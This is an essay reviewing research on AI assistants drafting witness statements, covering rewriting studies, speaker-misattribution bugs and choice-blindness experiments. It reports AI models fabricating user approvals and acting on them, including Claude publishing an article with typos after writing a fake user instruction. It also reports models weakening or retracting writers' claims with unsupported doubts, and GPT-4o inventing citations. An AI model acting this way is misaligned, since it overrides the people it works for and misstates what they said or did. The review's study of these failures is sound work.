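*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) may be the most relevant rewriting study, because witness statements are personal stories, at least in form. In it, three leading models each rewrote 300 true first-person accounts from oral histories, online forums and written recollections. The requests were to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice, or simply to rewrite it.

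In the improved versions, phrases like "I saw" and "I walked" and words like "because" became less common, while hindsight phrases such as "looking back" and "I now realize" became more common. The differences were modest, but they matter in a witness statement, which needs to record what the witness perceived at the time and how they reached their conclusions. "I looked up because I heard a bang" is useful evidence about when the witness started watching, unlike a reflection on how quickly life can change.

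Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the overall change by 32%. It almost completely stopped the loss of action and perception verbs, but hindsight still increased. Sometimes the request seemed to lead the model to dramatize. One writer had described noticing a stranger's sad username while scrolling through a chat server and messaging them to ask if they were okay. Claude, asked to preserve this writer's voice, added "Something inside me shifted" and set the scene "one evening", though the original passage gives no time of day.

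The rewrites kept most of the overall meaning, according to a computer measure of similarity. But that score would barely change if a rewrite dropped "I think" or added that something happened in the evening, and either change could matter in a legal case.

People tend to object when an AI states their feelings for them. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a writing tool whose early testers complained when they typed "I was..." and the AI finished the sentence with an emotion they did not have. The testing was informal, and the testers saw the suggestion while they were thinking about that sentence, whereas an emotion added in the middle of a finished page is easier to miss.

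The rewritten stories also became more like each other, as did the AI-edited essays and political opinions. Calder and colleagues point out that if two police officers run their statements about the same incident through the same AI, the results may be nearly identical, and a defence lawyer could suggest that the officers had colluded.

### Models that weaken claims

Some assistants weaken a writer's claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. Recent OpenAI models often weakened the claims in these paragraphs. GPT-6 Astra did this the most, toning down 38% of the claims and retracting 7.9%. The four models from other companies toned down between 8% and 17% and retracted very few.

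GPT-6 Astra also added doubts that had no basis in the paragraph it was given, such as a remark that the results did not establish some conclusion. In paragraphs analysing results, it averaged 1.3 sentences of this kind per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Claude and DeepSeek added almost none in this test.

Whether the models added unsupported doubts depended heavily on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the models added any. Asking for scientific accuracy was enough to trigger them, and asking the models to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect. When the models wrote a critical review of the paragraph and then revised the paragraph in response, three OpenAI models retracted between 11% and 25% of the claims in a single round, while Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2%. In one case, the authors had written that their network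 had better stability properties, and the revision had them say "we therefore do not claim" that it did.

Some of this was good editing. Two doctoral students compared a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions, and both considered 13 of those justified and one unnecessary. The added doubts were less useful. The students checked 60 of them, from three models, and both judged 36 redundant and 16 warranted.

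In a witness statement, though, even a justified correction may be a mistake. A scientist who overstates a result should be glad of a correction, but if a witness is sure the light was red and has poor grounds for it, the court needs to know about both the certainty and the poor grounds, so that a lawyer can ask about them. An assistant that quietly changes "The light was red" to "I believe the light may have been red" hides the witness's overconfidence, which is evidence about how far to trust them.

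### The kind of text the user asked for

The studies disagree about whether models strengthen or weaken claims, but the changes often suit the kind of document the model was writing. For example, a page in a book of anecdotes needs an anecdote, a medical note usually has an examination section, newspaper stories tend to feature discoveries, and papers under review need caveats. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the conventions of each kind of writing and apply them regardless of what is in the source. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't fit every result. Science journalism tends to use confident language, and radiologists have conventions for expressing doubt, yet GPT-5.4 more often lowered the certainty of science news and raised that of radiology sentences.

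If the explanation is even partly right, the danger for a witness depends on what they ask for. "Write me a witness statement" calls for a confident eyewitness account, which would favour "I saw the blue car speed through a red light". "Make sure this stands up to cross-examination" is more like a request to satisfy a reviewer, and could add doubts the witness never had. Nobody in these studies tested either request, so this is a guess about which way each would change the statement, and the studies' percentages can't be applied to witness statements.

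Assistants seem to change claims less when they have a full account to work from and when the request is narrow. In the political study, the changes were smaller when the assistant was given a complete paragraph than when it was given a rating or bullet points. In the peer review study, polishing left most claims unchanged. But the student whose argument came back reversed had supplied a complete essay, and the instruction was only to fix the grammar. The peer review study was also designed to catch claims that became weaker, so it provides less evidence about whether polishing made any of them stronger.

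The choice of model also matters, though no company's models were faithful throughout. Claude Opus 5.5 left the computer scientists' claims mostly intact, but an older and smaller Claude model reversed the student's argument. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-6 Astra weakened far more claims than GPT-4o did. A witness whose assistant keeps "I think" in place can't assume that the next version will do the same.

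## Do models keep track of who said what?

A witness with no written notes might instead describe the collision to an assistant in a long chat. Suppose the assistant asks "Was the light red?" and the witness answers "maybe". Ten turns later, the assistant writes a draft that includes "As I stated, the light was red."

Models often make a text sound more certain when they rewrite it, as this draft does by turning "maybe" into "was". The draft also misrepresents the conversation, in which the assistant brought up the red light and the witness only declined to rule it out. A court reading "As I stated" would think the witness had volunteered the point and stuck to it. To avoid this, the assistant has to keep track of which words in the chat were the witness's.

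### One stream of text

A chat window shows each speaker's messages separately, but a language model reads the whole conversation as one long text. Tags in the text mark where each turn begins and whose it is. In an older Anthropic interface, developers sent Claude a single text with the labels "Human" and "Assistant" in front of the turns. Newer interfaces usually take each turn separately and add the tags without showing them to developers.

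Models learn in training what the tags mean. According to AWS's *Anthropic Claude Messages API*, Anthropic trains Claude on alternating user and assistant turns. But style also gives clues about who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that when text in an assistant's style was tagged as a software tool's output, a measure of the models' internal state still rated it 85% to 98% "assistant".

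Models can also write the user's side of a conversation. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), researchers had models write the user's next message. One mostly repeated the user's original question, but another wrote a sensible follow-up asking where the assistant got a distance it had used in a calculation. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) traces the user's role to a direction in a model's internal activity, and shows that pushing the model along it makes its writing more like a user's. Chat software normally stops a model at the end of its own turn, so users rarely see this.

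### "No that was your message!"

Models sometimes attribute their own words to the user. In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer described two cases in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, about Anthropic's coding program, in which Claude can edit files and run commands. In one, he asked Claude to preview an article and list its five worst typos. Claude listed them, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article with the typos still in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied "Ha, no that was your message!"

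In the other case, Claude had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to try the missing routes again. It then answered as if it were Dwyer, saying that this was enough and that he would check the other routes himself. This did less damage than publishing the article, but it is closer to what could go wrong in a witness statement, because Claude made up a first-person statement of Dwyer's plans with enough detail to sound like him.

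In April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) added cases from other people. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a type of AI chip, and then claimed the user had given that instruction. In another, Claude asked whether to save its progress to the project's history and treated its own text as the user's approval.

Dwyer asked a model something similar to "Did I say that?" and got a confident wrong answer, so asking this may not reliably catch errors in a draft. He could tell the answer was wrong only because he knew what he had typed. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is. Dwyer noticed it a few times in one day and then not again for months.

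### A fault in the software or in the model

Dwyer initially blamed the software around Claude, which he thought was labelling Claude's internal messages as his. If he was right, Claude read the labels correctly but the labels were wrong. Alternatively, the model may have misread correct labels or written a false user message itself.

Dwyer became less sure after readers reported similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. The problem often seemed to appear when a conversation neared the limit of what the model could take in at once. These reports make a bug specific to Claude Code less likely, although different companies' software could share the same mistake.

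*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, by the AI researcher Young, describes cases that look more like a fault in the model. While monitoring training runs on its own, Claude sometimes wrote itself a message labelled "Human" and then followed it. Someone who replied to Young had seen Claude write a message giving itself permission to save some changes. When that user objected that they hadn't typed it, Claude agreed and disregarded the message, unlike in Dwyer's case.

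Both explanations can be true at once. In May 2026 a user of Cursor, another coding program, found messages they had never sent, including "I choose B" in Chinese. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The software was prompting the model to continue after it had already finished replying, and the model was copying tags from its prompt into its output, where they could look like the user's messages. Cursor later reported that the first bug had become much less common and that it was still working on the fake messages.

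Anthropic has changed Claude Code in ways that address both explanations, though it did not link the changes to Dwyer's cases. In June 2026 it fixed a bug that made the program treat scheduled tasks and automatic messages from other software as keyboard input, so these can no longer approve a pending action. In another update around the middle of the year, it made notices from background tasks state that no human input had occurred, to prevent "fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". This wording suggests that Anthropic was also worried about approvals the model had made up.

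Both changes make it harder for an invented approval to trigger an action. A witness statement also needs protection against invented testimony, and the model can write "As I stated" without anyone having to approve an action.

### Remembering whose word it was

In the most direct test of this kind of memory, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026, *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*) gave six open models either a complete pair of words or only the first word and had the model supply the second. They then asked the model whether the second word had come from the user or from itself. Psychologists use similar tasks to study source monitoring, the way people judge where a memory came from.

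When the question came straight after the pair, the models identified all of their own words correctly. In a second experiment, they worked through a whole block of pairs before any questions. Without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. There were only two possible answers, so they credited most of their own words to the user. Overall, they were right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

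In a witness statement, an assistant that mistakes the witness's words for its own might leave something out. The opposite error is more dangerous, because the assistant can treat its own suggestions as part of the source account and attribute "red" to the witness.

Telling the models after each answer whether it was right made the two figures almost equal but didn't improve the average. The models' stated confidence didn't predict whether an answer was correct. This fits Claude's cheerful insistence that Dwyer had sent the message.

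The 38% does not estimate how often an assistant would misattribute a witness's words, because a single word gives few clues about who supplied it, whereas a witness's account has a subject and a style. Ranjan and colleagues also used older open models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Llama, and their results differed a good deal. One version of Gemma attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs without feedback.

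### When the model restates the conversation

An assistant may also remember that the user said something but change what it was. William Bensen, an independent researcher, calls this *utterance effacement* in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026). In one coding session, the user planned to connect the new work to an existing framework later, but first needed to escape a frustrating loop. The model called this the right decision and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'", which seemed to rule out the connection the user had only postponed.

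The other failure Bensen describes, *genitive dissociation*, occurs when a model loses track of its own contribution and may then attribute it to the user. Bensen had been developing a document with a model and asked whether "we" were sneaking a different section into the methodology. The model replied that "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section". This assigned the work to Bensen alone, although Bensen makes clear that it was joint. The claim about the red light was also joint, since the assistant supplied "red" and the witness supplied "maybe".

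The evidence for both failures is thin. Bensen picked the two examples from personal sessions because they were unusually clear, and coded all the results without a second rater. No model from the ten families tested recognised the reversal in the coding example without help. Bensen takes this to mean that the change is hard for models to detect. But the models' answers tended to support giving the later work less priority, and the reply could have meant only that today's plan would leave that work out. Without a second rater, it is hard to tell whether the models missed the change or interpreted the reply differently from Bensen.

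Bensen's warning about summaries is more convincing. When a conversation gets too long, coding programs such as Claude Code and Cursor summarise the early part. If the summary says "User confirmed the light was red", the model drafting the statement may never see the user's "maybe". It could then copy the summary faithfully and still be wrong. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) is part of research on tracing a phrase back through several turns, but a witness would need the original chat to find the missing "maybe".

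### Whose statements the model relies on

Even if an assistant keeps track of who said what, it still has to choose whose statements to rely on. *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, by Pan, Fan and colleagues, tests whether 26 commercial and 26 open-weight models favour information from the user or from their own earlier turns. The commercial models favoured the user to varying degrees. Among the open models, ordinary assistants favoured the user strongly, and those trained to reason step by step only weakly. Training on people's preferences increased the bias towards the user, while training on written-out reasoning reduced it.

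The benchmark measures whose statements a model relies on, not whether it keeps track of who made them. A bias towards the user could help when an assistant drafts a witness statement, since the witness was there and the assistant was not. But if the assistant guessed that the light was red and then attributed that guess to the witness, the bias would presumably make it rely on the guess more.

Models can also repeat their own mistakes when the user hasn't objected. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, give an example in which a user asked for code using one method and later asked to switch to another. The model kept a setting from the old method, which caused a bug. It wrote the code correctly when its earlier reply was removed.

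That suggests giving the drafting model only the user's messages, so that it can't copy the assistant's suggestions. In Huang and colleagues' tests on ordinary chats, this lowered reply quality only modestly. It would work for a witness who types a full account, but if the witness only answers "maybe", the model would also need to see the question, "Was the light red?", clearly marked as the assistant's and not as evidence.

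### Two linked models

Clear labels did help in an October 2026 experiment by Xu, described in *Mine or Yours?*. Two copies of the same small model had to choose a delivery service, but Xu gave them different priorities, such as speed for one and reliability for the other. Xu then created an artificial link that let one copy read the other's stored internal state directly. When asked for its original priority, the receiving copy gave its partner's in about 49% of answers in both models tested, even though the partner's name was in the material it read.

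The 49% figure is weak evidence about ordinary chats, because people don't draft statements through a link like this. The comparison with text messages is more useful. When the partner sent a short message signed with its name, the receiver never claimed the partner's priority as its own. When the message was unsigned, one model made this mistake in 14.6% of answers and the other never did. These results are encouraging for a drafter that keeps names attached to what people said, although a short signed message is much easier to follow than a long chat.

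### Several people in the record

Some assistants store facts from past conversations and look them up when they seem relevant. Storing names with those facts is not enough if the search does not use them. In an example from *GroupMemBench* (2026), one such system had the sender's name on every message from a group chat but searched by topic. It returned three posts by one colleague and missed the message from the person asking.

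Memory systems can also mix up speakers who share a name. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) describes a test in which one memory held facts from ten conversations. For questions about a speaker who shared a name with someone in another conversation, 54% of the model's prompts included a fact from another speaker's conversation. When the facts were also filtered by whom each speaker had been talking to, this fell to 30%. These figures cover only what went into the prompts, and the model might still have answered correctly.

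A review, *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), reports that assistants shared in homes, care settings and cars can attribute one person's history to another. If a couple shared an account and both discussed the collision with the assistant, one partner's memory could end up in the other's statement and be counted twice, like the neighbour's remark about speeding.

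Errors can also enter before any drafting begins, when software turns a recording into a transcript. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, compared transcription systems on 129 office meetings, the same meetings with added noise, and recordings of dinner parties. They used the score

error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number missing, *I* the number added and *N* the number actually spoken. They compared each person's words separately and required the system to recognise the same person from one recording to the next. A correctly heard word credited to the wrong person therefore counts as an error, and can count twice, as missing from one speaker and added to another.

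The best system had an average error rate of 47.1% across the three sets of recordings, and the next best had 54.8%. This rate counts both misheard and misattributed words, so it doesn't mean that 47% of the words were attributed to the wrong person. The recordings were difficult because they had a single microphone channel and people often talked over each other. Vispute and colleagues work for the company that makes the best system, so its lead needs independent confirmation.

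No comparable rate seems to be available for medical notes. The nearest evidence comes from the telephone consultations in Fox and colleagues' study, where two AI scribes recorded patients' descriptions as the doctor's findings.

Source-bound drafting therefore needs a record that matches each statement to the right speaker. If a transcript credits the neighbour's remark about speeding to the witness, an assistant can follow the transcript exactly and still attribute the neighbour's claim to the witness. Comparing the draft with the transcript wouldn't reveal the error, so somebody would have to listen to the recording or ask the witness.

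## Do signers notice what a draft has added?

Asking the witness usually means giving them the draft and asking whether it is right. All three views of AI drafting rely on this check to some degree. If people tend to miss what a draft has added, the view that signing makes the words the signer's own is weakened most, because it has no other safeguard.

### Checking rewritten resumes

Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, measured how much a careful reader catches. Takano paired each of ten made-up resumes with two job advertisements and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the resume to suit each job. Takano ran each pairing three times under each of three conditions, for 180 runs in total. The first condition used an ordinary prompt. The second used the same prompt with instructions not to add unsupported facts, upgrade qualifiers or recast experience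 in one field as experience in another. The third used the ordinary prompt, and a person then corrected the model's work.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from another company, compared the results with the original resumes, a list of each candidate's true claims and a list of plausible things the candidate lacked, such as particular certificates. Takano counted a claim as unsupported if the writing model had invented it, inflated it or dropped a limiting word such as "basic".

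| Version | Resumes with at least one unsupported claim | Average number per resume |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Prompt forbidding additions | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| Ordinary prompt, then human review | 75.0% | 2.82 |

Before the review, 58 of the 60 resumes in the third version had at least one unsupported claim. The reviewer removed every unsupported claim from only 14 of them and introduced one into a resume that had none, which left 45 resumes (75%) with at least one. The prompt forbidding additions seems to have done better, at 50%, although the difference could be due to chance.

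What the reviewer caught depended on the type of error.

| Type of error | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name or other identity details | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Something on the list of things the candidate lacked | 47 | 14 | 70.2% |
| True claim altered, such as an inflated role | 94 | 34 | 63.8% |
| Limiting word dropped | 22 | 10 | 54.5% |
| Other new claim | 244 | 111 | 54.5% |

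The original resumes had no names on them, and the model sometimes made one up. Few people would overlook a stranger's name at the top of their own resume. The removal of the word "basic" is much easier to miss, and it is the same kind of change as removing "I think" from the sentence about the red light. The invented cyclist belongs in the last row, with the plausible new claims, nearly half of which got through the review. A witness might do better, but that result is a reason to doubt that signers will always catch inventions.

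Many of the errors started from something true, especially in resumes that combined two careers. The model gave the title "Design Engineer" to a designer who also did web development, and described a German lawyer's legal practice as leading localization programmes, which adapt products for other languages. Only four resumes combined careers, so the pattern is tentative.

The reviewer was best at catching false claims that the candidate met a job requirement. Each advertisement asked for something the candidate didn't have, and the model's resumes claimed it in 47% of cases. After the review, 2% did, compared with 5% for the prompt forbidding additions. Takano thinks this is probably because the reviewer's checklist ended with a comparison between the resume and the job's requirements. If so, a specific question made the reviewer notice more, and asking a witness how they know the light was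 red may help in the same way.

A newer model, Claude Fable 5, still produced unsupported claims in 18 of 20 resumes (90.0%) when given the ordinary prompt, with an average of 4.65 per resume. It invented no identities, which is an improvement, but the remaining errors were of the kinds the reviewer had found harder to catch.

We can't infer from this experiment how much a real applicant would notice. The resumes were synthetic, and the only reviewer was Takano, who had 60 of them to correct and confirmed one without editing it. An applicant has just one resume to read and knows the life it describes, but has to rely on memory where Takano had a written list of every true claim, and may be happy to leave a flattering addition in place. The count of missed errors is also somewhat uncertain. In a check of 20 resumes, the AI judge was right about 18, and the disagreements were over what counted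 as embellishment.

### Warning people about AI

People might read a draft more carefully if they knew how AI tends to change writing. Röttger and colleagues tested this with 669 new writers in their second study of political opinions. Most writers saw a pop-up that they had to acknowledge before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. Some pop-ups mentioned changes that writers generally dislike, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Others mentioned welcome changes, such as clearer writing, and some mentioned both kinds.

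None of the three warnings clearly changed how often writers edited the AI paragraphs or preferred them to their own. Writers who saw no pop-up edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs, about the same as in the first study, and preferred the AI's version in 57.8% of cases. Each group had fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why people accept distorted text, but it doesn't follow that the writers knew what they were accepting.

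A general warning doesn't show which sentence has changed, so a writer could believe it and still see nothing wrong with the paragraph. Other writers may have noticed that the draft made them sound more extreme and not minded. They are entitled to accept that change in a statement of opinion, but not in sworn evidence.

Warnings have also done little to help eyewitnesses. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2018) describes witnesses who picked someone from a line-up and were later shown a different person as their choice. Witnesses who were told about possible mistakes noticed the swap sooner, but they did not notice more of the swaps. A line under a draft saying that AI can make mistakes is therefore unlikely to achieve much by itself.

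### Defending answers they never gave

The line-up experiment belongs to research on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice when someone attributes to you a choice you didn't make. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park rated how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. The survey was on a clipboard with a hidden patch of glue on the back. When people turned the first page over, the glue pulled off a slip of paper, exposing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

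The researchers then asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them. Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Independent raters who read the transcripts judged that 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who did object usually thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. A signer who spots a discrepancy might similarly blame their own notes instead of the draft.

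In a second experiment, during the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) secretly replaced people's answers about taxes, healthcare and other issues with answers that favoured the opposing side (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% of them accepted a total score that put them in the other political camp. Those who described themselves as politically engaged, or certain of their views, were no better at noticing the changes.

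Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found much the same with AI-written text. Fifty people read pairs of AI answers and chose the better one in each. Sometimes the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant was then shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

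Someone reading a drafted statement is in a similar position. They have to approve a text written as their own account, usually without their original words to compare it with. If a lawyer later asks why they said the light was red, they may find reasons in the statement, as the participants found reasons in the altered answers.

The resemblance is imperfect because people who ask for a draft know that something else wrote it, whereas nobody expects ink on a clipboard to change. This difference may matter a good deal. In the study *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected 12% of altered answers in an experiment that used a magic trick on paper, but 41% in another that involved a computer. One suggested explanation is that people know computers malfunction, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

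People may also find it easier to recognise a false report of an event than a false report of their opinion. In *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2017) altered details in statements that students had typed about a filmed assault. The students noticed about 75% of the changes when interviewed within two days, but only 37% after a month. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017), however, most participants accepted altered answers about a filmed kidnapping as their own. In both studies, the researchers asked direct questions about the altered details, and a signer skimming a draft would not get such questions.

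How the witness checks the text could matter even more. Sagana and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which witnesses looked for errors in a transcript of their statement. The witnesses found 71.6% of the changes when they read the statement aloud themselves, but only 15% when the experimenter read it to them. This is worrying because people who can't read well depend on an officer or a voice assistant to read their statement back.

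Some people who don't object to an altered statement may still sense that something is wrong. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), Argentine participants were less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration. Asking witnesses how sure they are of each claim might therefore reveal problems that asking "Is this accurate?" would miss. However, the study dealt with political opinions, so the idea needs testing on drafted statements.

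### Signing without reading

Some signers don't read the text, so they can't notice a change. In 2010 it emerged that staff at large American mortgage companies had been swearing affidavits in foreclosure cases without reading them properly, even though they claimed in them to have personal knowledge of the borrowers' debts. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed around 10,000 documents a month, or about one for every minute of working time. Staff at other lenders made similar admissions, and in 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states.

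The lenders had a steady supply of prepared documents that needed signatures. No chatbot was involved, but a drafting assistant could make such a supply much cheaper. Even if Stephan had read every word, he had no memory of the loans, so he could have found an error only by comparing the affidavit with the lender's records.

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and deception, gave an expert declaration under penalty of perjury in *Kohls v. Ellison*, supporting the state against a challenge to Minnesota's law on election deepfakes. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o to help with drafting and had typed "[cite]" as a reminder to add references. The model inserted invented ones, and he did not notice, although he knew the subject very well. In January 2025 the judge excluded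 the declaration and refused to let him file a corrected version.

The reminder would have been useful if it had stayed in the draft, but the model replaced it with something that looked like a finished reference, so Hancock could no longer see from the page that he still had work to do. His mistake was also easy to prove because anyone could search for the articles, whereas an opponent can't look up whether a witness thought a light was red.

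Some people in Southern California may never have seen the text sent in their names. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution there, received an unusual number of emails opposing its proposed clean heat rules. According to Canary Media, one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Staff asked 172 people whether they knew about the emails sent in their names. Only five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the emails.

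Three out of five is far too small a sample to estimate how many letters lacked consent, and people surprised by the question may have been more likely to answer it. The agency said it had too few replies to draw a definite conclusion. According to Planning Magazine, it also did not establish that AI wrote the letters. Government Technology reports that the campaign's organiser attributed the volume of letters to outreach to more than half a million people. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a San Francisco Bay Area group is now accused of using AI against a similar rule.

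If the three people were right, nobody had adopted those letters, so there was no signer to notice what the drafts had added. A regulator could not have told them from letters someone had checked line by line.

### Whether people read more carefully when more is at stake

A defender of relying on signers could object that participants in most of these experiments had little at stake. They had no reason to worry about a survey in a park, whereas a witness could face prosecution and an applicant could lose a job. Röttger and colleagues accept that writers with more at stake might check AI text more carefully and edit it more.

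There is some evidence that people notice changes to statements that matter to them. In *Yes, I have sometimes stolen bikes* (2013), researchers altered people's answers about their own past misconduct. Participants missed only 14.9% of the changes when the interview followed straight away, and 36.5% when it came a week later. But they may have noticed the changes because they knew their own history well, rather than because the answers mattered to them. If so, a witness who cares a great deal about a traffic light but saw it for only a moment might still miss a change to that detail.

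Strong opinions also seem to help people notice changes. In the survey of moral opinions, Hall and colleagues found that participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they had strongly agreed or disagreed with the statement. When the original answer was at either end of the scale, participants still missed 31.4% of reversals.

In the most direct test, believing that a choice had real consequences did not help teenagers notice when it was switched. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, had 87 German pupils choose between pictures of items such as classroom chairs. Some believed that their headmaster would use their choices to decide what to buy for their school. When the computer showed them the chair they had rejected, 11.1% of this group noticed at the time, compared with 9.5% of the others.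 Results for younger children were inconsistent. The study was small, though, and the stakes were much lower than a prison sentence.

Hancock missed the invented references even though his professional reputation was at stake. One case can't show how often this happens, especially since experts who catch such errors before filing don't make the news. The people signing the mortgage affidavits, by contrast, each had thousands to get through a month and little to lose from any one of them, though a family could lose its home because of a false one.

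## Can a draft change what the signer remembers?

A witness who signs the collision statement without noticing the cyclist in it may have to answer questions about it in court a year later. If they remember no cyclist, they can say so, and that exposes the mistake. But if rereading the statement has given them a memory of a cyclist, they will repeat the mistake sincerely, and cross-examination is much less likely to expose it. Leggatt raised this worry in *Gestmin*.

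### Smashed cars and broken glass

In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. They began with 45 American students, according to University of Minnesota Libraries' *Problems with Memory*. People who were asked about cars that "smashed" into each other estimated higher speeds than people who were asked about cars that "hit" each other. As Cochran (2015) describes in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, people who had read "smashed" were also more likely to say a week later that they had seen broken glass, although there wasn't any.

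In the *misinformation effect*, misleading information that people receive after an event changes what they report remembering of it. In experiments, people usually witness an event, receive false information about it, and then take a memory test. In a well-known version from 1978, described in Noba's *Eyewitness Testimony and Memory Biases*, students watched a slideshow of a small red car hitting a pedestrian, and the false information concerned a traffic sign. Many people who see a stop sign and later read about a yield sign remember a yield sign. Researchers compare their answers with those of people who received no false information to separate the effect of the suggestion from ordinary forgetting.

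Stille and colleagues report that the effect is stronger when there is a long gap between the event and the false information, when there is a short gap between that information and the test, and when people trust the source. In one early experiment, a false account misled people less if it seemed to come from the guilty driver or his lawyer than from an innocent bystander. Peripheral details of an event are also easier to change than central ones.

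Drafted statements often meet these conditions. The trial preparation that Leggatt described has the same timing, and witnesses have some reason to trust a draft based on their own notes. A draft can probably change their memory of the colour of a light they saw for a moment more easily than their memory that there was a collision.

### Where a memory seems to come from

A witness may clearly remember a cyclist and still not know whether they saw the cyclist at the junction or read about them in the draft. Judging where a memory came from is called source monitoring, and the standard account of it is a 1993 review by Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay. Sagana and colleagues explain that people use cues to tell what they experienced from what they picked up elsewhere, and that these cues fade with time. People can make mistakes because the memory is weak, or because they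 judge it carelessly or under social pressure.

This suggests asking witnesses about the memory itself. A research review in the International Chamber of Commerce's report *The Accuracy of Fact Witness Memory in International Arbitration* (2020) recommends asking whether a memory is clear or murky, and what the witness was thinking at the time. People are better at spotting details that came from somewhere other than the event when they know their memories may have several sources and have to name the source of each detail. "Do you remember seeing a cyclist, or reading about one?" is therefore a better question than "Was there a cyclist?"

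Witnesses can also supply the false detail themselves. In experiments on *forced confabulation*, Maria Zaragoza and colleagues made people invent answers about an event they had witnessed. The participants knew they were making these answers up, but later mistook some of them for things they had seen.

An assistant could cause this without writing anything false. If it asks "What colour was the cyclist's helmet?" and won't continue without an answer, the witness may type "white, I suppose". The white helmet then becomes part of the source account. The ICC review advises interviewers never to press a witness to speculate, and to accept "I don't know" in answer to any question. It also warns against encouraging hesitant answers, because encouragement can make witnesses more confident than they should be.

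### Changing witnesses' own answers

Most misinformation experiments put the false detail in someone else's account. Cochran instead put it in the witness's own answers, the closest older parallel to a faulty draft.

Cochran's 180 participants, all students, watched a three-minute online slideshow in which a man steals a woman's wallet. About 15 minutes later they answered ten questions, each on a 15-point scale. One asked how tall the thief was, with answers from five feet seven inches to six feet two. After another break, Cochran showed them their answers again, having moved three of the ten by four points. Someone who had said five feet ten might now see six feet. He told half the participants that the answers were their own and the other half that they came from another participant. To make sure people took in the altered answers, he followed each with a difficult question, such as what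 brand the thief's jacket was. After a third break, the participants answered the original ten questions again.

On average, people's new answers to the altered questions moved about one point towards the alteration, a quarter of the distance Cochran had moved the original answers. That would be half an inch on the height question. Answers to the other seven questions did not drift in either direction. People gave the same answer as before to 39% of the altered questions. When they changed their answer to one of these questions, they moved it towards the alteration 81.5% of the time.

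The contrast may be slightly exaggerated, because seeing their true answers to the other seven questions probably reminded people what they had said. Cochran also chose the direction of each alteration more or less at random, so some of the "misinformation" moved people closer to the truth. A more serious limitation is that he couldn't tell who had noticed the alterations, because he asked only at the end and in general terms. Between 4% and 36% of participants suspected the purpose of the study, depending on how strictly he counted.

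Cochran, Greenspan, Bogart and Loftus published this experiment in 2016 with a second one that did record who noticed. According to Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?*, its 379 participants watched a man steal a stereo from a car and picked him out of a line-up of six. The researchers later showed some of them a different face as their choice and asked how they had made it. Over half of them missed the switch. Then everyone saw the line-up again. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) reports that 54% of those who had missed the switch now picked someone new, compared with 13% of those who had noticed it.

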